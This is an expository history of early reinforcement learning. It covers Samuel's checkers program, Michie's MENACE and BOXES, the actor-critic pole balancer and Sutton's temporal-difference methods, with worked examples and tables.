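In a 1948 report, Alan Turing sketched a machine that learns by trial and error. Its table of behaviour starts with gaps. When the machine reaches a configuration with no listed action, it picks one at random and enters it in the table tentatively. A "pain" signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them all permanent. Turing did little more with the idea. An obvious weakness is that one pain signal cancels every tentative entry, including the good ones.

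Several inventors built learning machines out of motors and relays. Claude Shannon's mechanical mouse Theseus, demonstrated in 1952, found its way through a maze by trial and error, with its memory in relays under the maze floor. In his 1954 doctoral thesis at Princeton, Marvin Minsky described an analogue machine made of parts he called SNARCs, for Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators. He meant these parts to resemble the adjustable connections in a brain. The same year, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a neural network on a digital computer and trained it by trial and error.

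### Minsky's question

Minsky named the credit-assignment problem in 1961. He considered a task with a million decisions, such as winning a game of chess, and asked whether each decision could receive a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only if the decisions were largely independent, and that machines whose decisions were so independent could not solve hard problems. He agreed with Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, who doubted that a win, loss or draw alone gave a chess program enough information to learn anything in the time available.

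Minsky's example of failure was a program by R. M. Friedberg that was designed to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them on a very simple simulated computer and checked whether they had done the assigned task. After a success, it became more likely to use each of those instructions in the same place again. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky argued that it failed because it rewarded instructions one at a time, when only a group of instructions that does a job together can deserve credit.

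### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel had already written a checkers program that learned at every move, without waiting for the end of the game. It ran on IBM's early computers. He completed the first learning version in 1955 and showed it on television in February 1956. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described how it worked.

The program judged a position with a formula he called the scoring polynomial:

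score = piece advantage + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Each feature *f* measures how the two sides compare in some respect, such as mobility, and each weight *w* sets how much that feature counts. The piece advantage compares the two sides' pieces, counting a king as one and a half ordinary pieces. Samuel supplied 38 other features, and the program used 16 of them at a time. It repeatedly compared how useful these features were, and when one had ranked last eight times, it moved that feature to the end of the reserve list and replaced it with the next one on the list.

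To choose a move, the program looked ahead, usually at least three moves and up to 20 if captures were pending. It scored the positions at the end of each line of play and worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of 8 and −3, while another allows replies that lead to 2 and 4. The first move is worth −3 and the second 2, so the program plays the second and gives the present position a backed-up score of 2.

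A backed-up score is usually more reliable than a direct one because it takes account of what can happen next. Samuel's idea was to adjust the weights until the direct score of a position resembled its backed-up score. If the match were perfect, he pointed out, a glance at the board would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game. At each turn the program compared two numbers:

delta = backed-up score of the present position − direct score saved from its previous turn

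A positive delta suggested that the earlier score had been too low, so the features that had raised it needed more weight and those that had lowered it needed less. A negative delta suggested the opposite. The program adjusted the weights indirectly, through a running correlation *C* for each feature that measured how often the sign of the feature's contribution agreed with the sign of delta. After each agreement, *C* moved 1/*N* of the way towards 1, and after each disagreement it moved 1/*N* of the way towards −1. *N* rose in steps from 16 to 256, so the correlations changed quickly at first and more slowly later. The program then set the weights from the correlations, exaggerating large differences. For instance, if two features had correlations of 0.6 and 0.25, the first received four times the weight of the second.

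Samuel's method has the same logic as a sweep of value iteration, since it corrects the value of one position using the values of the positions that follow. Samuel developed it without drawing on Bellman's work. Sutton and Barto trace his inspiration to a 1950 paper by Shannon, who had suggested that a chess program might improve its own evaluation function as it played. In 1961 Minsky noted, but only in a footnote, that Bellman's dynamic programming could back up values exactly for some problems.

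### The danger of a constant score

Samuel described a flaw in this logic in a footnote. The program adjusted its formula to make its scores agree with its later scores, and a useless formula can do this perfectly. If the score were the number of squares on the board, every position would score the same, delta would always be zero, and the program would learn nothing. To prevent this, Samuel included the piece advantage in the score with a weight the program could not change. He argued that because captures change the piece advantage, the score could not settle on a constant.

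Sutton and Barto think this makes a useless formula less likely but does not rule it out, because the adjustable features could cancel the fixed one. An exact cancellation would require some combination of the other features to match the piece advantage in every position, which seems unlikely with only 16 features. But they are right about the deeper problem that Samuel's program received no reward for winning and did not treat the end of a game specially. Its scores were tied to the results of games only because the side with more pieces tends to win.

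This may explain why the program sometimes got worse with practice. It trained by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game and took over Alpha's when Alpha won. After Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, on the assumption that the learning had gone wrong. Samuel compared the search for good weights to climbing towards the highest point of a landscape, where a drastic change could move the program off a minor peak. Sutton and Barto suggest that the change may instead have moved the program away from scores that were consistent with one another but had little to do with winning.

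### How well it played

In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It played extremely badly in the first seven. Some fairly good amateurs who faced it during games 15 to 21 found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point.

Samuel found several causes. When an opponent blundered, delta was positive even if the earlier score had been right, so he made the program respond more cautiously to positive deltas. He also made it replace features more slowly. A third fault was in credit assignment. Because the program ignored very small deltas, it tended to credit the position just before a spectacular move instead of the quiet moves that had prepared it. Samuel made the program keep comparing the present position with the same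 earlier one until delta was large enough to count, and then correct the earlier position's score. He admitted that this could send the credit too far back. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, though the two series are hard to compare because a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha for part of the time.

Samuel had also tried a simpler method, which he called rote learning. The program stored positions from its games with their backed-up scores, eventually about 53,000 of them. When a three-move search ended at a position whose stored score came from an earlier three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. At first it had trouble finishing games. With two kings against one, almost every move leads to a position that is still winning, so the scores didn't distinguish the moves that made progress. Samuel solved this by shrinking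 each score slightly every time it moved back a level, which made a quick win worth more than a slow one, as a discount factor does.

Rote learning produced good openings and sound endgames but a poor middle game. Adjusting the weights produced a good middle game but weak openings, and after 28 games that version still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel concluded that memorizing helped most where results came long after the moves that caused them, and generalizing helped most where there were too many positions to memorize. He reported that a computer could learn in 8 to 10 hours to play better than the person who had programmed it. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported a much stronger program that relied partly on learning from recorded games but still could not outplay checkers masters.

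### Matchboxes and beads

Donald Michie took the opposite approach and used only the final result. He had trained as a biologist, and the British Library's *Biology in machine intelligence* describes his first learning machine as a simulation of how animals learn by trial and error. He built it from matchboxes and called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. Noughts and crosses is the British name for tic-tac-toe.

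*Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes how MENACE works. The machine always moves first and has 287 boxes, one for each position it can face, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. Each box holds coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square. The operator shakes and tilts the box for the current position, and the first bead to roll into a V-shaped corner at the front decides the move.

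The box for the empty board needs only three colours, for a corner, an edge and the centre, with four beads of each. Suppose MENACE draws a centre bead and the opponent takes the middle of the top edge. Seven squares are free, but the left and right sides are mirror images, so the second box has four colours, with three beads of each. MENACE draws a bead for the bottom left corner, and the opponent has to block the diagonal at the top right. The third box has two beads for each of the five free squares. MENACE happens to draw one for the top left corner, which blocks the opponent's top row and threatens two lines at once, only one of which the opponent can block. The last box has one bead for each of the three free squares, and MENACE draws the one for the winning square.

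In the machine's first tournament, each box used in a game gained three extra beads of the chosen colour after a win and one after a draw, and lost the drawn bead after a defeat. The table shows how this win changes the chance of repeating each move, and how a defeat would change it for boxes with the same contents.

| MENACE's move | Beads for that square | Chance before | After a win | After a defeat |
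|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 12 | 33% | 47% | 27% |
| Second | 3 of 12 | 25% | 40% | 18% |
| Third | 2 of 10 | 20% | 38% | 11% |
| Fourth | 1 of 3 | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Because the later boxes start with fewer beads, the same reward or punishment changes them more. Michie intended this because he thought more recent choices were more likely to be responsible for the result. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones within a single game. If MENACE blunders and still wins, the blunder earns three beads, and only many more games can correct the mistake.

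Michie then had a Pegasus 2 computer simulate the machine at about a game a second. When both sides learned, they played almost like experts after a few hundred games. Against an opponent that moved at random, the learner never became infallible. Michie blamed overly strong rewards, which had led the program to premature conclusions that it never entirely unlearned. He also changed the program to measure each result against the average of its past results, so a draw counted as a success for a player that usually lost and a failure for one that usually won.

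### Balancing a pole

In 1968 Michie and R. A. Chambers applied the same idea to a physical control problem. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that can move along a short track. The controller repeatedly pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and has to keep the pole up without running out of track. Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith had already trained a machine to do this in 1964, but they used a teacher who could balance the pole and so supply the correct push. Michie and Chambers's program, BOXES, received only a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track.

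The cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning can take any value, so there can't be a matchbox for every state. The program divided each of the four quantities into a few ranges and treated each combination of ranges as one box. For each box, it recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push left and after a push right, and used these records to choose which way to push. *BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart*, a University of New South Wales page on a later, simplified version, describes the rule as comparing a value for left with a value for right and choosing at random if they are equal.

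The time until failure gave BOXES more information than MENACE had, because a push made long before a fall got a better record than one made just before it. This time is the undiscounted return if every step before the fall earns a reward of 1. But BOXES still could not learn from a trial until the pole fell, so the better it balanced, the longer it had to wait. Barto, Sutton and Anderson chose the same task for their 1983 pole balancer, which could learn while the pole was still up.

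### Automata, a critic and STeLLA

Engineers were studying a simpler problem, in which there is only one situation and the learner has to find the best of several actions, as in Sutton and Barto's ten-action experiment. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician and physicist M. L. Tsetlin and his colleagues designed very small machines for it, called learning automata. Later versions adjusted the probability of each action. Psychologists' models of animal learning from the 1950s had used a similar rule, in which a reward after an action changes its probability *p* to

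*p* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*),

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.9, a rewarded action with a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.55. Such machines select among actions but connect them with nothing, since there is only one situation. An automaton in charge of the workshop could learn how often to repair the machine, but not that it should do so only when the machine is worn.

Widrow returned to the subject in 1973 with Narendra Gupta and Sidhartha Maitra. They altered a rule for learning from a teacher's correct answers so that it could learn from success and failure, and used it to train a program to play blackjack. After a win, the program treated its own decisions as correct, and after a loss it treated the opposite decisions as correct. Widrow's group called this "learning with a critic" to distinguish it from learning with a teacher, and Sutton and Barto took the word "critic" from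 their paper.

In New Zealand, John Andreae had been developing a system called STeLLA since the early 1960s. It learned by trial and error and built an internal model of its world. A process called "leakback" passed credit from later situations to earlier ones. Sutton and Barto consider leakback close to the updates used in modern reinforcement learning, but Andreae's work was not well known and had little influence on the field.

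### Why the research thinned out

These projects were exceptions, as research on genuine trial-and-error learning became rare in the 1960s and 1970s, until Harry Klopf revived interest in it. Barto recalls that when he and his colleagues went through the early literature in the late 1970s, he was surprised to find that many researchers who had meant to study trial and error had ended up studying something else.

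Farley and Clark were among the first to move from trial-and-error learning to pattern recognition. Near the end of their 1954 paper, they wrote that they hoped to build systems that could classify and generalize, and their 1955 paper was entirely about recognizing patterns. That task doesn't need trial and error, because the experimenter knows the right answer for each training example. Frank Rosenblatt wrote of reward and punishment, but his perceptron, a neural network that learned to classify patterns, corrected its errors by comparing its output with the right answer. Widrow and Marcian Hoff likewise compared their 1960 learning rule to a boss who looks for a better worker by trial and error, but the rule adjusted the weights to reduce the difference between the actual output and the desired one.

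Barto attributes the confusion between supervised learning and trial-and-error learning partly to the word "error". In supervised learning it means the distance from a known answer, while in "trial and error" it means only that something turned out badly. In Thorndike's terms, supervised pattern recognizers connected situations with responses but did not have to select the responses by trying them.

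Another cause was that most researchers in artificial intelligence turned to reasoning with symbols and regarded trial and error as a typical "weak method", one that applies to almost anything but does nothing very well. Minsky had helped to define the problem of learning from reward, but he wrote in the same 1961 paper that he doubted such gradual, statistical learning should be central to models of intelligence. Samuel thought that general-purpose neural networks trained by reward and punishment were far from practical use, because the networks people could build were so much smaller than those of animals.

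### Witten's controller

The most advanced idea of the period came from a descendant of STeLLA. Ian Witten first submitted it to a journal in 1974, included it in his 1976 doctoral thesis and published it in 1977. It was a controller for Markov decision processes that learned the values of states from experience. Sutton and Barto believe that it contained the first published temporal-difference rule, which in modern notation is

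*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)],

where α is a small step size. Suppose an owner who knows nothing of the workshop's probabilities currently values a worn machine at 10 and a good one at 20. The owner repairs a worn machine, pays 4 and now has a good one. With γ at 0.8, this single experience suggests a value of −4 + 0.8 × 20 = 12 for a worn machine. If α is 0.1, the estimate rises from 10 to 10.2.

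The rule uses only the reward and the next state that actually occurred, so it doesn't need a model. It can update a value after each step, whereas MENACE and BOXES had to wait for the end of a game or a fall. Unlike Samuel's method, it includes the reward, so a constant value function can't satisfy it in a problem like the workshop's. Running a good machine earns 10 and running a worn one earns 2, and no single number *c* equals both 10 + 0.8*c* and 2 + 0.8*c*.

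Hardly anyone working on learning noticed the work, probably partly because it came out of Andreae's little-known project at a time when few people were studying trial-and-error learning. It also combined two subjects with separate readerships. Control engineers usually started from a model and had little use for a rule that didn't need one, while the few researchers interested in learning from reward were reading animal psychology.

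## Temporal-difference learning, 1972 to 1988

Trial-and-error learning returned through a theory about brain cells. In 1972 Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist, proposed that each neuron seeks a local form of pleasure and avoids a local form of pain. He wrote a report that year, *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, and his 1982 book, *The Hedonistic Neuron*, developed the idea (Chessprogramming wiki, *A. Harry Klopf*).

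Klopf treated excitation by other neurons as a neuron's pleasure and inhibition as its pain. In his theory, when a neuron fires, the connections that made it fire can change for a short time. If more excitation follows, those connections grow stronger, and the neuron fires more readily when the same signals return. According to Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, the effect fades exponentially with the delay before that excitation. Klopf's theory applies Thorndike's law of effect to a single neuron. He called such a system a heterostat because it acts to maximize a quantity, whereas a thermostat keeps one steady.

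The Air Force paid a group at the University of Massachusetts in Amherst to find out whether Klopf's theory was new and worth pursuing. *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (Anderson, 1986) credits Klopf and three professors, Michael Arbib, William Kilmer and Nico Spinelli, with starting the project and keeping it going. Barto joined it as a postdoctoral researcher and Sutton as a graduate student. They found so little real trial-and-error learning in the earlier literature that they decided Klopf's ideas were worth pursuing.

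### Conditioning and changes in prediction

Sutton had studied psychology, and the next step came from experiments on animals. A dog that regularly hears a click just before it gets food will eventually learn a new trick with the click as its only reward. Psychologists call the click a secondary reinforcer. Secondary reinforcers offer a way around delayed reward, because an action can be reinforced as soon as it leads to an event that predicts the reward. A learning machine could do the same if it had a rule for turning neutral events into secondary reinforcers.

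Psychologists had a good rule for part of the problem. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant a shock was coming, then added a light to the noise and continued the shocks. The rats learned almost nothing about the light. The noise already predicted the shock, so the shock was no surprise, and it seemed that animals learn only when something surprises them. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this as an equation. If *R* is the strength of the outcome and *w*ᵢ is the strength of the animal's association between stimulus *i* and the outcome, then each stimulus present on a trial changes by

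Δ*w*ᵢ = *c*(*R* − Σ*w*),

where *c* is a step size and the sum covers all the stimuli present. When the noise alone accounts for *R*, the bracket is zero and the light gains nothing.

The equation treats a whole trial as one event, so it cannot represent timing within the trial. It also gets secondary reinforcement wrong. Suppose a dog has learned that a tone means food, and a trainer now presents a light followed by the tone, without food. Dogs can learn to respond to the light. But in the equation, *R* is zero and the tone's strength is positive, so the bracket is negative and the light should come to predict the absence of food.

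Sutton and Barto published a model in 1981 that works from moment to moment. It computes an output *y*(*t*), which adds together the food present at time *t* and the strengths of the stimuli present at time *t*. Each strength then changes by

Δ*w*ᵢ = *c*[*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1)] *x̄*ᵢ(*t*).

The term in brackets is the change in the output since the previous moment. The factor *x̄*ᵢ is a trace, a fading record of how recently stimulus *i* occurred. When the tone comes on, its strength raises *y*. The light that came just before it still has a trace, so the light gains strength although no food has arrived, and the rise in the prediction of food acts as a reward. The model also reproduces Kamin's result, because when one stimulus already predicts the food, the remaining rise in *y* is small and a new stimulus gains little strength.

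The model could undervalue a signal that reliably predicted food. Suppose a tone lasts one step, one unit of food follows for one step, and the tone's trace halves at every step. The food's arrival raises *y* from *w* to 1 while the trace is 1. When the food ends, *y* falls from 1 to 0 while the trace is ½. The two changes cancel when 1 − *w* = ½, so the tone's strength stops growing at ½, although food always follows. The end of the food reduces the tone's strength because *y* combines the reward received with the reward predicted. Sutton and Barto's next design separated the two.

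### An actor and a critic

That design appeared in a system for balancing a pole on a cart, the task on which Michie and Chambers had tested BOXES. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) argued that a single unit in a learning network faces a problem at least as hard as pole balancing. The unit has no information about the larger system that receives its output, and the feedback it gets is delayed and unexplained. They wanted to show that two neuron-like units could work under such conditions.

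The controller pushed the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, 50 times a second. A trial ended when the pole leaned more than 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 metres from the centre. Like Michie and Chambers, the three divided the possible situations into boxes.

| Quantity | Boundaries between ranges | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | −0.8 and 0.8 m | 3 |
| Cart velocity | −0.5 and 0.5 m/s | 3 |
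| Pole angle | −6, −1, 0, 1 and 6 degrees | 6 |
| Pole's turning velocity | −50 and 50 degrees per second | 3 |

This gives 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 162 boxes. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto also used 162 boxes in a 1985 study of the same task. In the equations below, *x*ᵢ is 1 for the box containing the current state and 0 for the other 161. The reward *r* is −1 when the pole falls or the cart reaches the end of the track, and 0 otherwise.

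One unit, the adaptive critic element or ACE, learns a number *v*ᵢ for each box, which predicts the discounted failure signal still to come. Its prediction *p*(*t*) is simply the *v* of the present box and usually lies between 0, for a box that seems safe, and −1, for one that seems about to lead to failure. At each step it computes

*r̂*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*p*(*t*) − *p*(*t* − 1),

with γ at 0.95. This is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, and researchers now usually write it as δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*). If the system moves from a box rated −0.4 to one rated −0.6, the error is 0.95 × (−0.6) + 0.4 = −0.17. If it moves to a box rated −0.1, the error is about +0.3. So the critic turns a signal that arrives once per trial into a verdict at every step, 50 times a second, while the pole is still up.

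When the pole falls, no box is active and *p*(*t*) is 0. A fall from a box rated −0.4 gives an error of −0.6, but a fall from one rated −1 gives no error, because the critic had already predicted the fall. The error signal had instead penalized the earlier moves that led into that box. A system that stays among boxes rated −0.4 also receives a small reward for survival, 0.95 × (−0.4) + 0.4 = +0.02 at each step.

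The other unit, the associative search element (ASE), chooses the direction of each push. Researchers now call it the actor and the whole arrangement an actor-critic. It has a weight *w*ᵢ for each box and pushes right (*y* = +1) if the current box's weight plus random noise is at least zero, and left (*y* = −1) otherwise. While the weights are near zero, the noise determines the direction, so the actor tries both. As a weight moves away from zero, the choice in that box becomes nearly certain.

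### Eligibility traces

Both units learn from the same error, but each keeps its own record of what deserves the credit:

*v*ᵢ ← *v*ᵢ + β*r̂*(*t*) *x̄*ᵢ(*t*) for the critic

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + α*r̂*(*t*) *e*ᵢ(*t*) for the actor

The numbers α and β are step sizes, and *x̄*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ are eligibility traces. The critic's trace rises when the system visits box *i* and then shrinks by 20% per step. The actor's trace follows the product *y*(*t*)*x*ᵢ(*t*), so it also records the direction of the push, and it shrinks by 10% per step. The actor's trace of a push falls to 12% of its initial size after 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

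Because the actor's trace has a sign, the same rule works for pushes in either direction. If a push to the right precedes a positive error, the trace and the error are both positive, so the weight rises and that push becomes more likely in that box. If the push was to the left, the trace is negative, so the weight falls and a push to the left becomes more likely. A negative error reverses both effects. The idea of a connection that stays eligible for a short time came from Klopf, and the conditioning model had used a trace in a similar way.

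Politis and Licata report that in the Amherst group's own simulation, BOXES was keeping the pole up for an average of about 4,000 steps, or 80 seconds, after about 100 trials. The actor and critic reached more than 60,000 steps, or 20 minutes, within 100 trials. Michie and Chambers's original program had once reached 72,000 steps, but it took 600 trials and used a different simulation. Unlike BOXES, the critic could learn before the pole fell.

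Demetrios Politis and William Licata, engineers at the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan, made an early attempt to check the result, with mixed success. They hoped to use the method to sharpen radar images. They had the Amherst program but wrote their own simulation, and they reported an error in the Amherst program. With the error corrected, the pole hit its limit within a single time step and the system could learn nothing. When they lengthened the pole from 0.25 metres to 10, the system learned well, and in one typical run it passed 10,000 steps on the 28th trial. But a pole 40 times as long falls about six times more slowly, so this test supports the learning rule more than it does the published numbers. The published experiment used a pole a metre long, and the faulty program may have been a different version from the one used in that experiment.

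A more serious limit was that people who understood the task had chosen the boundaries of the boxes, including the narrow ranges near vertical where the direction of the push matters most. In his thesis, Anderson instead gave the actor and the critic the raw measurements, along with hidden units that learned their own features by backpropagation. This version needed around 8,000 trials on average to learn the pole task, compared with about 70 for the version with ready-made boxes. The same program structure also solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg.

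### Prediction by itself

The pole balancer worked, but nobody could say exactly why, because the critic, the actor, the noise and the boxes all affected the result, and the critic was learning about a policy that kept changing. In his thesis, Anderson thanked Sutton for showing him that the most important step in science is to simplify a question by isolating the issues. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) isolated the critic by removing the actor, and studied how well the critic's learning rule could predict any quantity, whether or not it was related to reward.

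His example is a forecaster who estimates each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The usual learning method waits until Saturday and compares every forecast with the weather. A temporal-difference method compares each forecast with the next day's. If the chance of rain was 50% on Monday and is 75% on Tuesday, then days like Monday should get a higher forecast, and the forecaster can make the correction on Tuesday.

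To relate the two methods, take a sequence of observations that ends in an outcome *z*, such as 1 for rain and 0 for none. The learner makes predictions *P*₁, *P*₂, …, *P*ₘ with a formula whose weights are *w*. The supervised rule changes the weights for each prediction by

Δ*w*ₜ = α(*z* − *P*ₜ)∇*P*ₜ,

where ∇*P*ₜ lists how fast the prediction would rise if each weight increased. When *P* is a weighted sum of the inputs, this is the 1960 rule of Widrow and Hoff. With hidden layers, it is backpropagation. Either way the learner must store everything until *z* arrives.

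The error can be split into steps. If *P*ₘ₊₁ stands for the outcome *z*, then

*z* − *P*ₜ = (*P*ₜ₊₁ − *P*ₜ) + (*P*ₜ₊₂ − *P*ₜ₊₁) + … + (*P*ₘ₊₁ − *P*ₘ),

because everything between the two ends cancels. For instance, if the forecasts on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday are 50%, 75% and 60%, and it then rains, Wednesday's error of 50 points is 25 − 15 + 40.

The learner has to add up these errors for every prediction in the sequence. Wednesday's error contains all three changes, Thursday's contains the last two and Friday's only the last. Sorting the total by change instead of by prediction gives a new rule:

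Δ*w*ₜ = α(*P*ₜ₊₁ − *P*ₜ)(∇*P*₁ + ∇*P*₂ + … + ∇*P*ₜ).

The learner uses each change in prediction to correct all earlier predictions. If the weights stay fixed until the end of the sequence, the total weight change is the same as under the supervised rule. But the learner can compute each part as soon as the next prediction is available, and it needs to store only a running sum of the slopes. For sequences of up to *M* steps, Sutton estimated that this can take as little as 1/*M* of the memory and computing speed that the supervised rule needs.

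This version treats a forecast made yesterday and one made a month ago alike. Sutton's generalization, TD(λ), gives the older ones less of the correction:

Δ*w*ₜ = α(*P*ₜ₊₁ − *P*ₜ)(∇*P*ₜ + λ∇*P*ₜ₋₁ + λ²∇*P*ₜ₋₂ + …),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The last bracket is an eligibility trace. If *e*ₜ is its value now, the next value is ∇*P*ₜ₊₁ + λ*e*ₜ, so a learner never has to look back through its history.

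With λ at 1, TD(λ) is the supervised rule computed step by step. With λ at 0, it becomes

Δ*w*ₜ = α(*P*ₜ₊₁ − *P*ₜ)∇*P*ₜ,

which is the supervised rule with the next prediction in place of the outcome. This is bootstrapping in its purest form, since the learner corrects one guess using another. Only the last prediction of a sequence ever meets the real outcome, and what it learns passes back to the others over later sequences.

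Sutton also extended the method to quantities that accumulate over time, such as the time until a pole falls. The change in prediction is then replaced by the newly added amount plus the next prediction minus the previous one. Multiplying the next prediction by a discount factor γ gives the TD error δ, and the trace shrinks by a factor of γλ per step instead of λ.

The workshop example shows how the trace assigns credit. An owner who values both states at 0 repairs a worn machine for a reward of −4, then runs it for a reward of 10, and it stays good. With γ at 0.8 and a step size of 0.1, the repair produces an error of −4 and lowers the worn state's value to −0.4. Running the machine then produces an error of 10. With λ at 0, this second error changes only the good state's value, and the worn state's value stays at −0.4. With λ at 1, the worn state still has a trace of 0.8, so its value rises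 by 0.1 × 10 × 0.8 = 0.8, to +0.4. After this single experience, the worn state's value already reflects the income that the repair made possible.

All these rules need successive predictions of the same event. Someone who forecasts each day whether it will rain exactly a week later predicts a new event every time, so the rules can't learn from the changes between forecasts. Sutton's remedy is to forecast for every shorter interval as well. Monday's seven-day forecast can then learn from Tuesday's six-day forecast, because both concern the following Monday.

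### Why a guess can be better than the truth

Sutton used a board game to show how a learner could do better by relying on its own next prediction instead of the actual outcome. In his example, long experience has shown that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In a new game, a player reaches a position nobody has seen before, moves from there to the bad position, and wins anyway. A supervised learner rates the new position as winning because its only example ended in a win. A TD learner rates it as bad because it led to a bad position. The TD learner is probably right, since the win came from luck later in the game. If the player had lost, the supervised learner would have put the new position's chance of winning at 0%, and the TD learner's estimate of 10% would again be closer.

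The argument assumes the Markov property, which means that the future depends only on the present position. Sutton described a case where this assumption fails. If the bad position always leads to a win when it is reached from the new position, the supervised learner rates the new position correctly and the TD learner does not. If the TD learner's rating of the bad position is inaccurate, that error also carries over to the new position. Sutton thought that the order of events would help learners more often than it misled them, but this is a judgement about the world that cannot be proved mathematically.

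To measure the advantage, he chose a very simple process that unfolds over time. Seven states, A to G, are arranged in a row. A walk starts at D in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A, where the outcome is 0, or G, where it is 1. The learner estimates the probability of finishing at G from each of the five inner states. The true values for B, C, D, E and F are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Each inner state had its own weight, so generalization between states could not affect the result.

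Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and tried seven values of λ, from 0 to 1. In one experiment, each learner went through the same ten walks repeatedly until its predictions stopped changing. Sutton then measured the root-mean-square error, a kind of average distance between the predictions and the true values. The error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1, which is the supervised rule. The journal printed the wrong graph for this experiment and later published an *Erratum*. The error axis of the correct graph runs from 0.19 to 0.25, and each point has a standard error of about 0.01, so the difference between λ = 0 and λ = 1 is far larger than chance would explain.

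This looked impossible, because the Widrow–Hoff rule is known to find the predictions with the smallest error on its training examples. But the predictions that best fit ten past walks are not necessarily the best for the next one. Suppose that in the board game the bad position had occurred ten times, with one win, before the lucky game. It now has two wins in 11 games, or 18%. The supervised rule settles on 18% for the bad position and 100% for the new one, which fits the past games as well as any predictions could. With λ at 0, the rule settles on 18% for both. This is the better prediction for the new position, which has occurred only once and led to the bad one, so the bad position's 11 games are a better guide to its chances than its single win.

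In another experiment, Sutton presented each learner's ten walks only once, started the predictions at 0.5, and tried a range of step sizes. The supervised rule again did worst at every step size, but the best λ was now about 0.3 instead of 0. To see why, suppose the first walk goes from D to E to F and out at G, and the step size is 0.2.

| λ | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
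| 0.3 | 0.509 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With λ at 0, the favorable outcome changes only the prediction for F, and more walks are needed before it affects E and D. Repeated presentations hide this slowness, but it puts a learner that sees each walk only once at a disadvantage. With λ at 1, the outcome affects the prediction for every state in the walk at full strength, but so does the walk's random variation. Intermediate values of λ trade some speed for less noise. The best value depends on the problem, so 0.3 should not be taken as a recommendation beyond this random walk.

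### What was proved, and Dayan's addition

Until 1988, nobody had proved that any TD method would converge to the correct answer. Witten had sketched a proof in 1977, but Sutton thought the theorem itself was probably false. Convergence was a natural concern because TD methods bootstrap, meaning they update estimates using other estimates, and so might drift away from the correct answer.

Sutton proved that with λ at 0, the expected predictions converge to the true values from any starting weights under certain conditions. The process must be Markov, every sequence must end, and the step size must be small enough. The predictions must be weighted sums of the inputs, and the inputs for different states must be linearly independent, which means that no state's input is a linear combination of the others'. Individual predictions still fluctuate around the true values as new sequences arrive.

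He also explained the first experiment. When the training data are presented repeatedly, the rule with λ at 0 converges to exactly the predictions obtained by counting how often each state followed each other state, treating those frequencies as the true probabilities, and calculating from them. That calculation needs a table with an entry for every pair of states and, after each new observation, an amount of work that can grow with the cube of the number of states. The TD rule reaches the same answer with one number per state and never builds a model.

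Sutton could not prove convergence for values of λ between 0 and 1. He expected the jitter to die out if the step size shrank, but could not show it, and he had no theorem on how fast the methods learn. His theorems also did not cover most practical uses, because they assumed linear independence. This requires at least as many weights as states, which rules out the sharing of weights that backgammon or chess would need.

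Peter Dayan extended Sutton's convergence theorem to every λ in *The Convergence of TD(λ) for General λ* (1992). For λ = 0, he adapted Watkins's analysis of Q-learning to show that a slightly modified rule converges with probability one, so the predictions themselves converge and not just their averages. He also found that when the inputs are not linearly independent, the method still converges in his setting, but to a different answer from the supervised rule. Later work found combinations of bootstrapping and function approximation in which the estimates grow without limit.

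Barto recalls his surprise that one of his students had improved on a central part of Samuel's famous checkers program. He was even more surprised to find that backing up one prediction from a later one, as both Samuel and Sutton did, is a basic operation of dynamic programming. In his paper, Sutton compares designing a TD method with formulating a dynamic programming problem. Both require writing down how successive values should be related. Dynamic programming then solves the resulting equation, while a TD method treats each departure from that relation as an error to learn from.

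### Dopamine

Temporal-difference learning began with ideas about neurons, and researchers connected it to neurons again in the 1990s. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded single cells in monkeys' brains that release dopamine, a chemical that many researchers had associated with pleasure. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey received a drop of juice without warning. After a light or sound had signalled the juice many times, the cells fired at the signal and hardly at all at the juice. If the signal came but the juice did not, their firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due.

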